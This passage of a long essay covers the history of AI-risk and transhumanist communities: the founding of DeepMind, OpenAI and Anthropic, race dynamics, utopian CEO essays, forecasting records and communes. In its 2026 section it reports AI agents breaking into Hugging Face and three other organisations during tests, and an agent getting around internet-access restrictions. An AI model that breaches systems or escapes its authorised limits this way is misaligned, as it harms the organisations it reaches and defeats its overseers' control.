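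Utopian thinking played a part in the quarrel, though probably a small one. Bostrom had argued that delay prevents an enormous number of happy future lives, and anyone who accepts this will find slow paperwork hard to tolerate. He also wanted to shield brilliant people from every distraction, including many dealings with colleagues that might have protected them. But researchers with no grand vision also resent paperwork, and one of the worst frustrations involved a project to help people already alive. In 2020 Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a successful project that forecast the spread of COVID-19. A donor offered to pay, but the university's rules made the money too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside programmers. Universities have similar disputes with laboratories and business schools that grow quickly on outside money.

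The closure is therefore weak evidence against the institute's vision. The institute had outlasted its first grant by sixteen years, and several organisations continued its work. When its staff listed threats to the institute in 2019, many of them named trouble with the administration, including a hiring freeze. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" around then. He and his senior colleagues had considered joining a college, moving to the physics faculty or leaving Oxford altogether, but they were reluctant to give up the university's name.

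## From warning about advanced AI to building it

The Future of Humanity Institute studied superintelligence without trying to build it, but several readers of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had the money and contacts to try. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique of predictions about AI, lists Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among the book's endorsers. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended it on his blog in February 2015 and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By December he and Musk had co-founded OpenAI to develop it. People with similar fears helped to found DeepMind and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main competitors. Critics accuse all these founders of starting the race they warned about.

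### Why careful people wanted to be first

In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, Altman wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. According to the copy in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers for something like start-up pay. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

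People who argue for building advanced AI assume that it is coming whatever any one group does. They also assume that its first builder will have great influence over what follows, and that some builders would take more care than others. On this view, a careful group that stays out doesn't stop AI from being built and leaves the decisions to careless people. Yudkowsky made much the same argument in 2000, when he was trying to build AI before nanotechnology arrived.

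The argument counts the benefit of a careful group joining the race but leaves out the risk added if others hurry in response. Suppose a careless builder would bring a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and a careful one 10 per cent. If a careful group enters and has a one in four chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 17.5 per cent. But its entry may also make everyone hurry. If hurrying adds more than 2.5 percentage points to the risk, the world would have been safer without the careful group. In general, entering helps only when s(u − c) is larger than the risk added by hurrying, where s is the group's probability of finishing first and u and c are the careless and careful builders' risks. These figures are invented, and nobody in 2015 could have estimated the real ones.

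Anyone who considers themselves careful can argue that they should build advanced AI before someone careless does. Altman and Musk used this argument to start OpenAI as a competitor to Google, which already owned DeepMind, whose founders also worried about AI. Some OpenAI researchers then came to distrust OpenAI and left to start Anthropic. Each new company may displace another careful group as easily as a careless one, so the benefit shrinks as more companies join, while the pressure to hurry grows.

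The premise that AI was coming anyway deserved more scrutiny than it got. *Making AI Inevitable* points out that Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, the best-known prophets of the Singularity, and relied on expert surveys instead. But ideas about the Singularity were common among AI researchers, and the surveys may have included too many people who held them. If so, the surveys partly measured how widespread the belief Bostrom wanted to check was. Even a correct forecast would not have shown that the date was fixed, since founding a well-funded laboratory can bring it forward.

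### Three companies and their early backers

DeepMind's clearest tie to the early community is its co-founder Shane Legg. According to the Wikipedia entry *Shane Legg*, he worked at WebMind, a start-up founded by Ben Goertzel, and in 2008 completed a doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence". Another version of the entry mentions a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute, but its source is an introduction to an interview on a self-published blog. Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman the next year. In 2011 Legg told the blogger Alexander Kruel that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

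According to the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, and then met Thiel at a party at his house. Thiel's fund invested in their company. This is the strongest evidence that the institute helped an AI company get started, because hardly any investors wanted to fund general AI in 2010.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, also invested in DeepMind, but people sometimes exaggerate his part. Commenting on a post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he said that he had missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He had heard the Singularity Institute's warnings about this kind of company before he invested. In an interview published by GiveWell (2011), he credited the institute with first bringing the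 problem of Friendly AI to his attention, and quoted a Google researcher who advised AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky even if they found it annoying.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. In a 2016 email quoted by Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk wrote, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress." Two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, recalled that he was worried Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and met Bostrom by the end of 2015, according to a commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*.

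The emails show real concern about safety, mixed with ordinary calculation. In June 2015 Altman was also planning a public letter about regulating AI. In Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he suggested releasing the letter only once the laboratory was under way, partly because he thought more people would then support it. Musk agreed. That November, in an email OpenAI has since published, Altman promised that the bylaws would require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that researchers' contracts would refer to this rule.

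OpenAI's 2018 charter went further. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's concern in it about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". To avoid such a race, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. This promise would make "careful people first" more than a reason to compete, but OpenAI has never acted on it.

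In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, accusing him of not being consistently candid with it. Within five days the board reinstated him, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor. A law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Whoever was right about Altman, the directors could not enforce their decision against the employees and Microsoft.

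Holden Karnofsky had once held a seat on that board. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years, and Karnofsky became a director with shared oversight of OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. Good Ventures, the foundation that paid the grant, acknowledged in its grant notice that OpenAI was then working mostly on advancing the state of the art.

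Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI's real gain was approval as a safety project. This is more persuasive than the claim that OpenAI needed the money to exist. An anonymous commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalled that Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join, with "no worries if not". OpenAI (2024) reports that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant was roughly a fifth of the total. The grant was large for a donation, but far smaller than the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019.

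*Pathways to AGI* (2026), which tracks how people move between AI companies, dates Anthropic's founding to between December 2020 and February 2021, when a group of senior researchers left OpenAI because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Dario Amodei became chief executive. Much of the early money came from the AI-risk community. Tallinn led a first round of $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, took part. Bankman-Fried led the next round, worth $580 million, in 2022.

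*Pathways to AGI* credits Anthropic with useful research on how AI models work inside, but argues that its success sped up the commercial race that its founders had partly hoped to moderate. Some of the founders had worked at OpenAI on scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data and computing power, and both companies later used these laws to plan their models. Anthropic's early conduct is some evidence against the charge. It had trained a first version of its model Claude by spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, and it released Claude to the public only in March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

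### What would have happened anyway

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, but he was also teasing an opponent and had an interest in making OpenAI's critics share the responsibility. Yudkowsky considers the founding of OpenAI a disaster.

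The case for Altman's claim rests on timing. In 2010 most academic researchers avoided talking about general intelligence, and people who took the Singularity seriously gave DeepMind ambition and some of its first funding. DeepMind's sale to Google then frightened Musk and Altman into starting OpenAI. OpenAI bet earlier and more heavily than its rivals on larger language models, and it released ChatGPT while Google was keeping a comparable system mostly internal. Google responded by rushing out its own product. If nobody had feared superintelligence, Google might have kept using language models quietly in search and translation for some years.

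Almost none of the essential ingredients of advanced AI came from the transhumanist and AI-risk communities. In 2012, academics in Toronto showed that neural networks running on graphics chips, which Nvidia had developed for video games, could recognise images far better than older methods. Google and Facebook soon hired the field's leading researchers at great expense, and in 2017 a Google team working on translation published the transformer, the design on which large language models are based. A program that can write, translate and produce computer code is commercially valuable even to people who have no view on the Singularity.

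Market shares give some idea of the demand, but they do not settle the question. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) quotes figures from early 2025 that put Microsoft's share of the market in generative models at 39 per cent, Amazon's at 19 per cent, Google's at 15 per cent, OpenAI's at 9 per cent and Anthropic's at 4 per cent. Three ordinary technology companies had nearly three quarters of the business, but Microsoft was largely selling OpenAI's models, Amazon sold Anthropic's, and Google owned DeepMind. The big companies would surely have built something similar eventually, but in practice they relied heavily on organisations started by people who were worried about AI.

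Those people may also have made the technology safer. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Legg and Paul Christiano, showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour when nobody could write down exactly what they wanted. Companies later used this method to make language models follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. The same safety research also helped spread the technology, because it made ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract millions of users.

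The evidence best supports a limited version of the charge. The AI-risk community probably brought the race to build general AI forward by some years, and it strongly influenced who took part. But it did not cause deep learning to succeed, and commercial development would have followed without it. Whether the community made a mistake depends on how useful the extra years would have been and how much worse the field's leaders would otherwise have been. People who expected banks, armies and advertising companies to control the field can reasonably regard the outcome as an improvement. MIRI now thinks that no company can build superintelligence safely, and on that view the community added three competitors and brought little benefit.

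### Essays about the good future

Leaders of the companies that grew out of these fears now also publish their hopes for AI. Altman's "The Intelligence Age" appeared in September 2024 and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" the following month. Amodei guessed that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, and he looked forward to the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. He avoided discussing uploaded minds and space travel because of their "sci-fi baggage". His hopes for health would have pleased most Extropians, but he also considered what might slow progress, such as the time experiments take and the need for data.

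Altman's "The Gentle Singularity", from June 2025, is closer to the older vision. He reported that scientists were already two or three times as productive with AI, and imagined doing a decade's research in a year or a month. As Fortune (2025) noted, he admitted this differed from an AI rewriting its own code, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The process he described is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion at a slower pace, with people still doing part of the work. Altman wanted researchers to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

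*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the two essays of 2024 and finds the same four moves in both. The writer denies being a prophet and then prophesies. He presents AGI as the next stage of history, and he mentions risks without letting them change the forecast. He also makes his company seem indispensable while hardly mentioning it as a business. Barkett argues that two competitors with different outlooks would not write so similarly unless their position in the industry pushed them to.

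This is a perceptive reading of two documents, though Barkett concedes that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity. A larger problem is that nearly any hopeful essay about a dangerous technology would fit the third move, because a writer who mentions risks and stays hopeful has by definition not let them change the conclusion. Barkett did not compare the documents with an essay from a similar company that lacked the pattern, or study how readers responded.

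Pérez-Urbina used a larger sample and a scoring system. He identified 19 executives and investors with unusual power over AI, collected 32 of their texts, and chose 14, two by each of seven authors. He marked sentences that expressed or rejected an excessive trust in technology. A sentence that called technology the engine of progress scored two points, and one that overvalued efficiency scored one. He added the points, divided by the length of the text, and subtracted a similar score for sentences that went the other way. In his example, a 2,000-word text with six two-point sentences and four one-point sentences has 16 points, or 8 per thousand words, before the subtraction.

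Ten of the 14 texts combined a nearly utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Every text except Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" acknowledged risks, and each that did followed this with a defence or a solution that favoured technology. Five of the seven authors became more enthusiastic about technology between their first text and their second.

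With only two texts per author, however, a change may reflect the occasion. Amodei's first text was a speech on his company's safety policy at a summit on AI safety, and his second was an essay about AI's benefits. The scoring also counts a proposal to reduce a risk by technical means as trust in technology, so a company that does technical safety research will score badly for describing its work. Pérez-Urbina treats the scores as guides to closer reading and warns against inferring anyone's beliefs from them. He also notes that 18 of the 19 people did not sign a March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and takes this as a sign that they disagreed with it. Musk, the one who signed, announced his own AI company that July. Hagy (2023) described him and Altman as racing to build a superintelligence that both feared.

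The two studies both read "Machines of Loving Grace" closely but disagree about whether it treats the future as settled. Barkett says it presents AGI as inevitable and resistance to it as something like a moral error. Pérez-Urbina counts it among the more responsible texts, because Amodei denies that technology brings progress by itself and proposes political as well as technical remedies. Their disagreement suggests that a text is poor evidence of what its author privately believes.

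Other critics look at the whole industry. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about a distant and vaguely defined AGI keep attracting investment because nobody can check them yet. The argument describes some fundraising well, but the paper is theoretical, relies on selected statements, and groups longtermists with investors who oppose regulation, although many longtermists ask for it. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical overview, accuses existential-risk studies of helping the industry spread speculation. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds that both people who fear AI and people who want to accelerate it tend to treat its course as fixed.

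The nearest thing to evidence that such talk has effects comes from United States Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined these hearings, in which industry witnesses often presented AI as unavoidable. William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that the genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal drew on the same idea when he argued that pausing AI was not feasible. He may have reached that view independently of the companies, and the witnesses also included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the letter asking for a pause.

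### Promises and pauses in 2026

The companies' actions in 2026 are better evidence than their essays. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It rewrote that policy in February, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This event best fits the critics' account, because the founders had justified competing by their willingness to be careful, and competition then limited how careful they could promise to be. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company that stops alone merely lets others pass it. That follows from the founders' original argument, which also implies that a careful company can almost never stop.

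Both companies had reasons to slow down that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and it suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses count against the idea that talk of danger is only advertising, since both companies lost valuable time. However, the pauses were short and came after the harm.

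On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Ten days later Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. The launch didn't break any promise, but it shows how little the call had changed the company's own timetable.

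OpenAI made the more expensive decisions. After one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access on 20 September, it paused other training and testing that used tools for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at the time, so holding back a new model was a real sacrifice, even if another public incident might have cost it more.

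On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed an accord at the White House. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but none of these limits how fast anyone may build. As of early October, OpenAI was still promising to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar promise before February.

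## Missed forecasts and how often ambitious ventures fail

Amodei expects AI to compress decades of progress in biology into a few years, and Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone. Nobody can check either forecast yet, but people in the circle where such expectations took shape have been making dated forecasts for more than thirty years, and many of those dates have passed. Most of the boldest forecasts were wrong. This counts against utopian thinking only if other forecasters, big projects and groups of idealists have done better.

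### Forecasts from the 1990s

In 1995 Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five other Extropians estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be eating asteroids. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) introduced a retrospective on their answers. Despite three more years of rapid progress in AI, neither development had happened by October 2026, so any estimate before that date was too early.

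Members and allies of the group made other forecasts that are easier to check. Elon University's archive of predictions records two made to *Wired*. Drexler said in 1993 that devices would shrink to the size of molecules around 2015, and Moravec, who wrote for *Extropy*, gave a date for the end of human work. In *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians mailing list to expect a "major storm" within fifteen years unless somebody succeeded quickly with AI. He thought collaborative filtering, in which software recommends things to people based on what similar people liked, would be the next invention as important as the computer.

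| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1993 | Molecular computing devices, with a million of that year's supercomputers in a pocket | About 2015 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1995 | No job that people do better than robots | 2040 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology, with human extinction as the default result | 2010 at the latest | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | A "major storm" | 2014 | Too vague to score |
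| Yudkowsky, 1999 | A seed AI surpasses humans | 2020 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Collaborative filtering as the next big technology | No date | Partly right |

A good phone in 2015 could roughly match a leading supercomputer of 1993. That was remarkable progress, but it was still only about a millionth of the computing power Drexler expected. Yudkowsky's forecast about collaborative filtering was closer. The technique helped make Amazon, Netflix and YouTube what they are, though few people would consider it as important as the computer.

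Some Extropians knew the danger of extrapolating a trend too far. In a 1996 post titled *PREDICTION*, a member recommended an old magazine article to the mailing list as a lesson in that danger. The article included a 1959 drawing of a couple dining on the Moon above a swimming pool and a golf course. The drawing gave no date for when this would happen, which the member called a "good move."

Well-known futurists outside the group have done badly too. In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu scored Kurzweil at 7 per cent. He took his sample from Wikipedia's list of futurists to avoid choosing people because they had been right. Karnofsky was more lenient. On his blog, Cold Takes, he described hiring researchers to check the predictions of the three most famous science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, and he concluded that futurists' record seemed fine. Scores from different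 judges are hard to compare because each judge has to decide whether to count vague predictions and ones that came true ten years late.

The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend more on its subject than on the forecaster's politics or hopes. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two analysts at an American think tank, listed a hundred technologies they thought very likely by 2000. Open Philanthropy examined this list. A panel assembled by Richard Albright also reviewed it, and judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half in each of the other fields. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed much the same in Kurzweil's predictions, which held up better for software than for hardware or biology. The Extropians' largest hopes, longer life and molecular machines, were in the fields where forecasters do worst.

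*Futurism's Track Record* gives a more general impression, based on wide reading rather than a systematic survey, that past futurists judged fairly well what would be possible but expected it too soon. Respectable opinion, by contrast, badly underestimated what was possible. Artificial intelligence has been hard for everyone to predict. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when it would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another and did not stand out from the amateurs. Regardless of when the predictions were made, they most often put AI 15 to 25 years away.

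### How much weight Yudkowsky's record deserves

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky had a habit of dramatic, overconfident prediction. Yudkowsky had just published his reasons for thinking that humanity was almost certain to lose control of AI, and Garfinkel thought many readers were accepting the conclusion because of who had written it. Garfinkel's clearest examples were the nanotechnological catastrophe Yudkowsky had expected and the plan to build a superintelligence by 2010. His more disputable examples included Yudkowsky's confidence that AI would improve in a sudden leap, inside one project, without much computing power.

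Garfinkel had already called his examples cherry-picked. After a long argument with readers, he explained that he had used the first ones that came to mind and should have said so. He still believed in the bias, but he conceded that he had not supported his main thesis well enough, which was that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other established researchers. He had never worked out how to balance a poor record of prediction against long experience with the subject.

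Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that half the examples were more than fifteen years old. Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person with the same name. Habryka compared the forecasts to a silly school essay and said he could write a more damaging list about any other leading figure in effective altruism. As Garfinkel answered, the comparison is weak because very few twenty-year-olds found an organisation and spend years on such a belief. Disowning a forecast does not remove it from the record, although someone who has understood the mistake is less likely to repeat it. In a dialogue he wrote in 2021, Yudkowsky acknowledged the dates he gave in 1999 and took some credit for having been wrong in a way anyone could check.

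Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a better objection. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought originality mattered more than calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. He argued that cautious researchers may have clean records only because they never proposed anything new. In an unexplored field, Ngo wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry." Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original but replied that being early can be a sign of overconfidence, because people who need less evidence reach conclusions sooner.

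Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, showed why the exact numbers matter to anyone deciding what to fund. Suppose AI will kill everyone with probability p, whether or not there is a pandemic. Preventing a deadly pandemic then does lasting good only in 1 − p of cases. Pandemic work keeps half its long-run value if p is 50 per cent, a twentieth if p is 95 per cent, and one ten-thousandth if p is 99.99 per cent, which Shah had heard second-hand was Yudkowsky's figure.

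Ngo replied that nobody should copy a single number from anyone. He imagined a donor who gives a 10 per cent chance to the claims behind Yudkowsky's research, while Yudkowsky gives them 90 per cent. The donor might halve Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence and then give it a 30 per cent weight in the final estimate. The result is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20 per cent, so the donor's estimate only doubles. This method is sensible, but the result depends on the 30 per cent weight, and a forecaster's record is one of the few things a donor can use to choose it. Ngo's argument works best for researchers looking for ideas, and Garfinkel's question is still fair for people dividing a budget.

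Several expectations that most experts once dismissed look much more plausible in late 2026. The heads of the leading companies now warn about machines with broad, human-like abilities, and AI helps develop its successors. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which makes the old fear that an AI would escape its test environment harder to ridicule.

Yudkowsky has also won at least one direct comparison. In 2021 and 2022 he and Christiano estimated the probability that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level, though neither solved the hardest problem. The result favours Yudkowsky, the more dramatic forecaster, by about two to one, but a single event that both men thought unlikely is weak evidence.

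He predicted less accurately how AI would be built. Language models needed far less hand-written design and far more computing power than he had expected. Improvement has taken years, and hundreds of people have worked on each step. His most important forecast, that a superintelligence made this way would kill everyone, remains untested.

### Bridges, power stations and drugs

Engineers and governments with no interest in utopia also miss their targets. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects in 136 countries, from railways to computer systems. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with Dan Gardner, he reports that about 48 per cent finished on or under budget. Only 8.5 per cent met both budget and schedule, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits.

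At that rate, ten ordinary large projects picked at random would have a 95 per cent chance of all falling short in some way. If ten transhumanist projects all fell short, that would therefore be no evidence that transhumanist projects have a special defect.

Flyvbjerg could sample only projects that kept usable records, and benefits are harder to trace than costs. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction costs, object that he measures overruns from an early estimate, made before planners have settled what they will build. Measuring from a later estimate would make the overruns smaller.

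A more serious difficulty with the comparison is that most of these projects were eventually finished. A railway that opens three years late at twice the price still carries passengers, but Drexler's assembler and de Grey's cure for ageing do not exist. Medical research may be a closer match. Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues (2014) counted 244 compounds that companies and universities had tested against Alzheimer's disease between 2002 and 2012, of which regulators approved one. The disease is hard to treat and scientists understood it poorly, so few people would blame the failures on utopian thinking.

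Flyvbjerg's figures also suggest that the most fragile plans are those that can't be carried out in small, useful steps. Nuclear power stations cost on average 120 per cent more than their budgets, but solar farms only 1 per cent more. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so its builders learn from the first hundred and can start selling electricity before they have installed the last. A nuclear plant is usually one huge object that earns nothing until it works. Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 and Drexler's factory had the same weakness, and neither had a working example to copy. By contrast, each of the companies that grew out of de Grey's research can succeed with one drug.

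### How long communes lasted

The best figures on groups that tried to live by a vision come from mostly nineteenth-century American communes. The anthropologist Richard Sosis (2000) compared 200 of them and found that 39 per cent of the religious communes still existed twenty years after their founding, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones. If the risk of closing was the same every year, about 5 per cent of the remaining religious communes and 13 per cent of the remaining secular ones would have closed each year, and half of the secular communes would have closed within five years.

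New Harmony, Indiana, was home to a religious commune and then a secular one. German Protestants led by George Rapp built the town, then sold it in 1825 to Robert Owen, a Welsh manufacturer who wanted to found a rational society without religion. Owen's commune lasted about two years. Rapp's followers moved to Pennsylvania, where their society survived until 1905 despite its rule of celibacy.

Strict rules like that one may have helped. In 2003 Sosis and Eric Bressler counted the sacrifices that each of 83 communes demanded, such as giving up alcohol, meat, private property or contact with outsiders. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, perhaps because the sacrifices deterred people who would not have done their share, but secular communes that demanded more did not. Sosis and Bressler suggest that members accept a sacrifice more readily when they believe it is sacred, while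 members of a secular group expect evidence that it is worthwhile.

Leverage's first organisation, where people lived and worked together under a secular plan, lasted eight years, longer than most of the secular communes Sosis studied. The Extropy Institute lasted about fifteen years, and MIRI has lasted twenty-six. But organisations like these two are much easier to keep going than a commune, because members can live at home and donate money.

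Sosis could study only communes that left some record, so he probably missed many that broke up in their first months. Survival also doesn't measure how well people lived, since a group can last because its members are happy or because they have nowhere else to go. His data do show that most attempts at a shared ideal life ended quickly, long before anyone worried about AI. Both kinds of commune had a grand vision, so the vision alone does not predict how quickly a commune ended.

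### What imagining a utopia does to people

Critics often say that utopian thinking distracts people from useful action. Julian Fernando, a psychologist in Australia, and five colleagues tested this in *Functions of Utopia* (2018). They distinguished three effects that imagining an ideal society might have on people: making them want to change their own society, making them more critical of it, or compensating them for its faults with a pleasant dream.

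In their first study, people who thought more about utopias reported more of all three. This could not show what caused what, so in the next study the researchers asked some participants to imagine an ideal society. Those participants were more willing than the others to criticise their society and to act to change it. A third study supported an explanation called mental contrasting, in which people first picture the better future and then compare it with the present, and the gap between the two moves them to act.

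Imagining success without comparing it with present reality may make success less likely. In a 1991 study, Gabriele Oettingen, who developed the idea of mental contrasting, and Thomas Wadden followed 25 women through a year-long weight-loss programme. Women who expected to succeed lost more weight than the others, but those with the most positive daydreams about being slim lost about 11 kilograms less than those with more negative ones. With so few women, this result is only suggestive, though later experiments have found similar effects.

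In further studies, Fernando and colleagues (2020) found that a green utopia, in which people live close to nature, motivated participants to change society more than a utopia of advanced technology did. The Extropians' technological utopia may therefore have done little to motivate the general public, even if it strongly motivated a few people.

All these studies of utopias measured intentions shortly after an exercise. Nobody followed the participants to see whether they joined a campaign or gave money, or whether their actions did any good. The participants were also ordinary citizens who thought about society for a few minutes, whereas Yudkowsky built his working life around a vision. Still, the results fit his case quite well. He compared a wonderful future with a frightening present and worked very hard, but his plan was wrong.

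### Bitcoin and other by-products

Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, remarked that the Extropians seemed to have disbanded "without directly accomplishing much". Max More replied in the comments that people from the community had created Bitcoin and developed AI. He added that the novelist Charles Stross had said the ideas in his book *Accelerando* came from years of reading the mailing list.

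The claim about Bitcoin has good support, although nobody has proved who invented it. *Extropy* published an article by Hal Finney on protecting privacy with electronic cash in 1993, as the contents page in Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2* shows. Szabo wrote four articles for the magazine, according to Reboil's *Extropy*, and spoke at an Extropy Institute conference about smart contracts, which are agreements that a computer program enforces. Bitcoin's unknown inventor, writing as Satoshi Nakamoto, described it in 2008. The first work he cited was a proposal by Wei Dai, another regular on the list. Finney received the first Bitcoin payment in January 2009. Tabarrok calls Finney, Dai and Szabo the likely candidates for Nakamoto, but each has denied it.

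The Extropians deserve only part of the credit for these developments. Bitcoin owes at least as much to the cypherpunks, a group of programmers who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography and who shared many members with the Extropians. It also uses methods that academic cryptographers worked out in the 1970s and 1980s. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, also began partly outside the community. Hanson proposed in 1990 that scientists should bet on disputed questions, and he promoted the idea among the Extropians for years, but economists in Iowa had already opened a market on the 1988 presidential election. More's claim about AI is the weakest of the three, since the community contributed little to neural networks. Its main contribution was to AI safety, a field that now employs researchers at every leading AI company.

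Whether these count as successes depends on what the founders were trying to do. More liked markets and disliked the state, so the links to electronic money and betting markets were not accidents. But few people joined the Extropians for a payment system, and it did nothing for a cryonics member who hoped to wake up in a new body. MIRI set out to make a superintelligence safe, so the existence of a field that studies the problem is a partial success by its own standard, though a donor who gave money to solve the problem might reasonably expect more.

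The historian McCray (2012), writing about Californian enthusiasts for space colonies and molecular manufacturing, recalls an older scholar's warning that enthusiasm is a "central motivating influence in technological development". Historians who count only finished inventions will miss people who made a subject exciting enough for others to enter. New Harmony also had by-products. One of Owen's sons directed geological surveys for the United States from the town, and another introduced the bill that founded the Smithsonian Institution. But Owen had promised a new kind of society, and any gathering of several hundred clever, energetic people will probably produce something valuable. Nobody has shown that the Extropians produced more than a similar group without their vision would have, because nobody has made that comparison.

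### The projects that nobody remembers

Nobody has a full list of the projects these communities started. People remember Bitcoin because it became valuable and Leverage Research because members came to fear demons, but they have forgotten most of the newsletters, start-ups and plans that ended after a year.

A made-up example shows how much selective memory can distort the record. Suppose the communities started 100 projects, of which 10 succeeded, 10 ended in disaster and 80 faded away. If people remember nine out of ten successes and disasters but only one in ten of the rest, they will remember 9 successes, 9 disasters and 8 others. Relying on memory, an admirer would put the success rate at about 35 per cent and a critic would put the disaster rate at the same figure, although both rates are actually 10 per cent.

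In *The Problem with Futurism*, a 1998 message to the Extropians list, Hanson complained that reporters never quoted More when he said something moderate. Academic journals had the opposite bias and rejected Hanson's papers if they dealt with large changes in the future. The public therefore heard wild forecasts from visionaries and timid ones from professors, and had little chance to learn what either group usually thought. Hanson proposed a betting market, which would reward people for being accurate, but it was illegal at the time.

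Perry's history of early cryonics avoids the problem better than most. He tried to trace every documented freezing of the early years, including those that newspapers didn't report, so his count gives a real failure rate. Someone could do the same for the wider movement by listing every project announced in *Extropy* and on its mailing list in a single year and tracing what became of each.

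## The case that utopian aims justify harm

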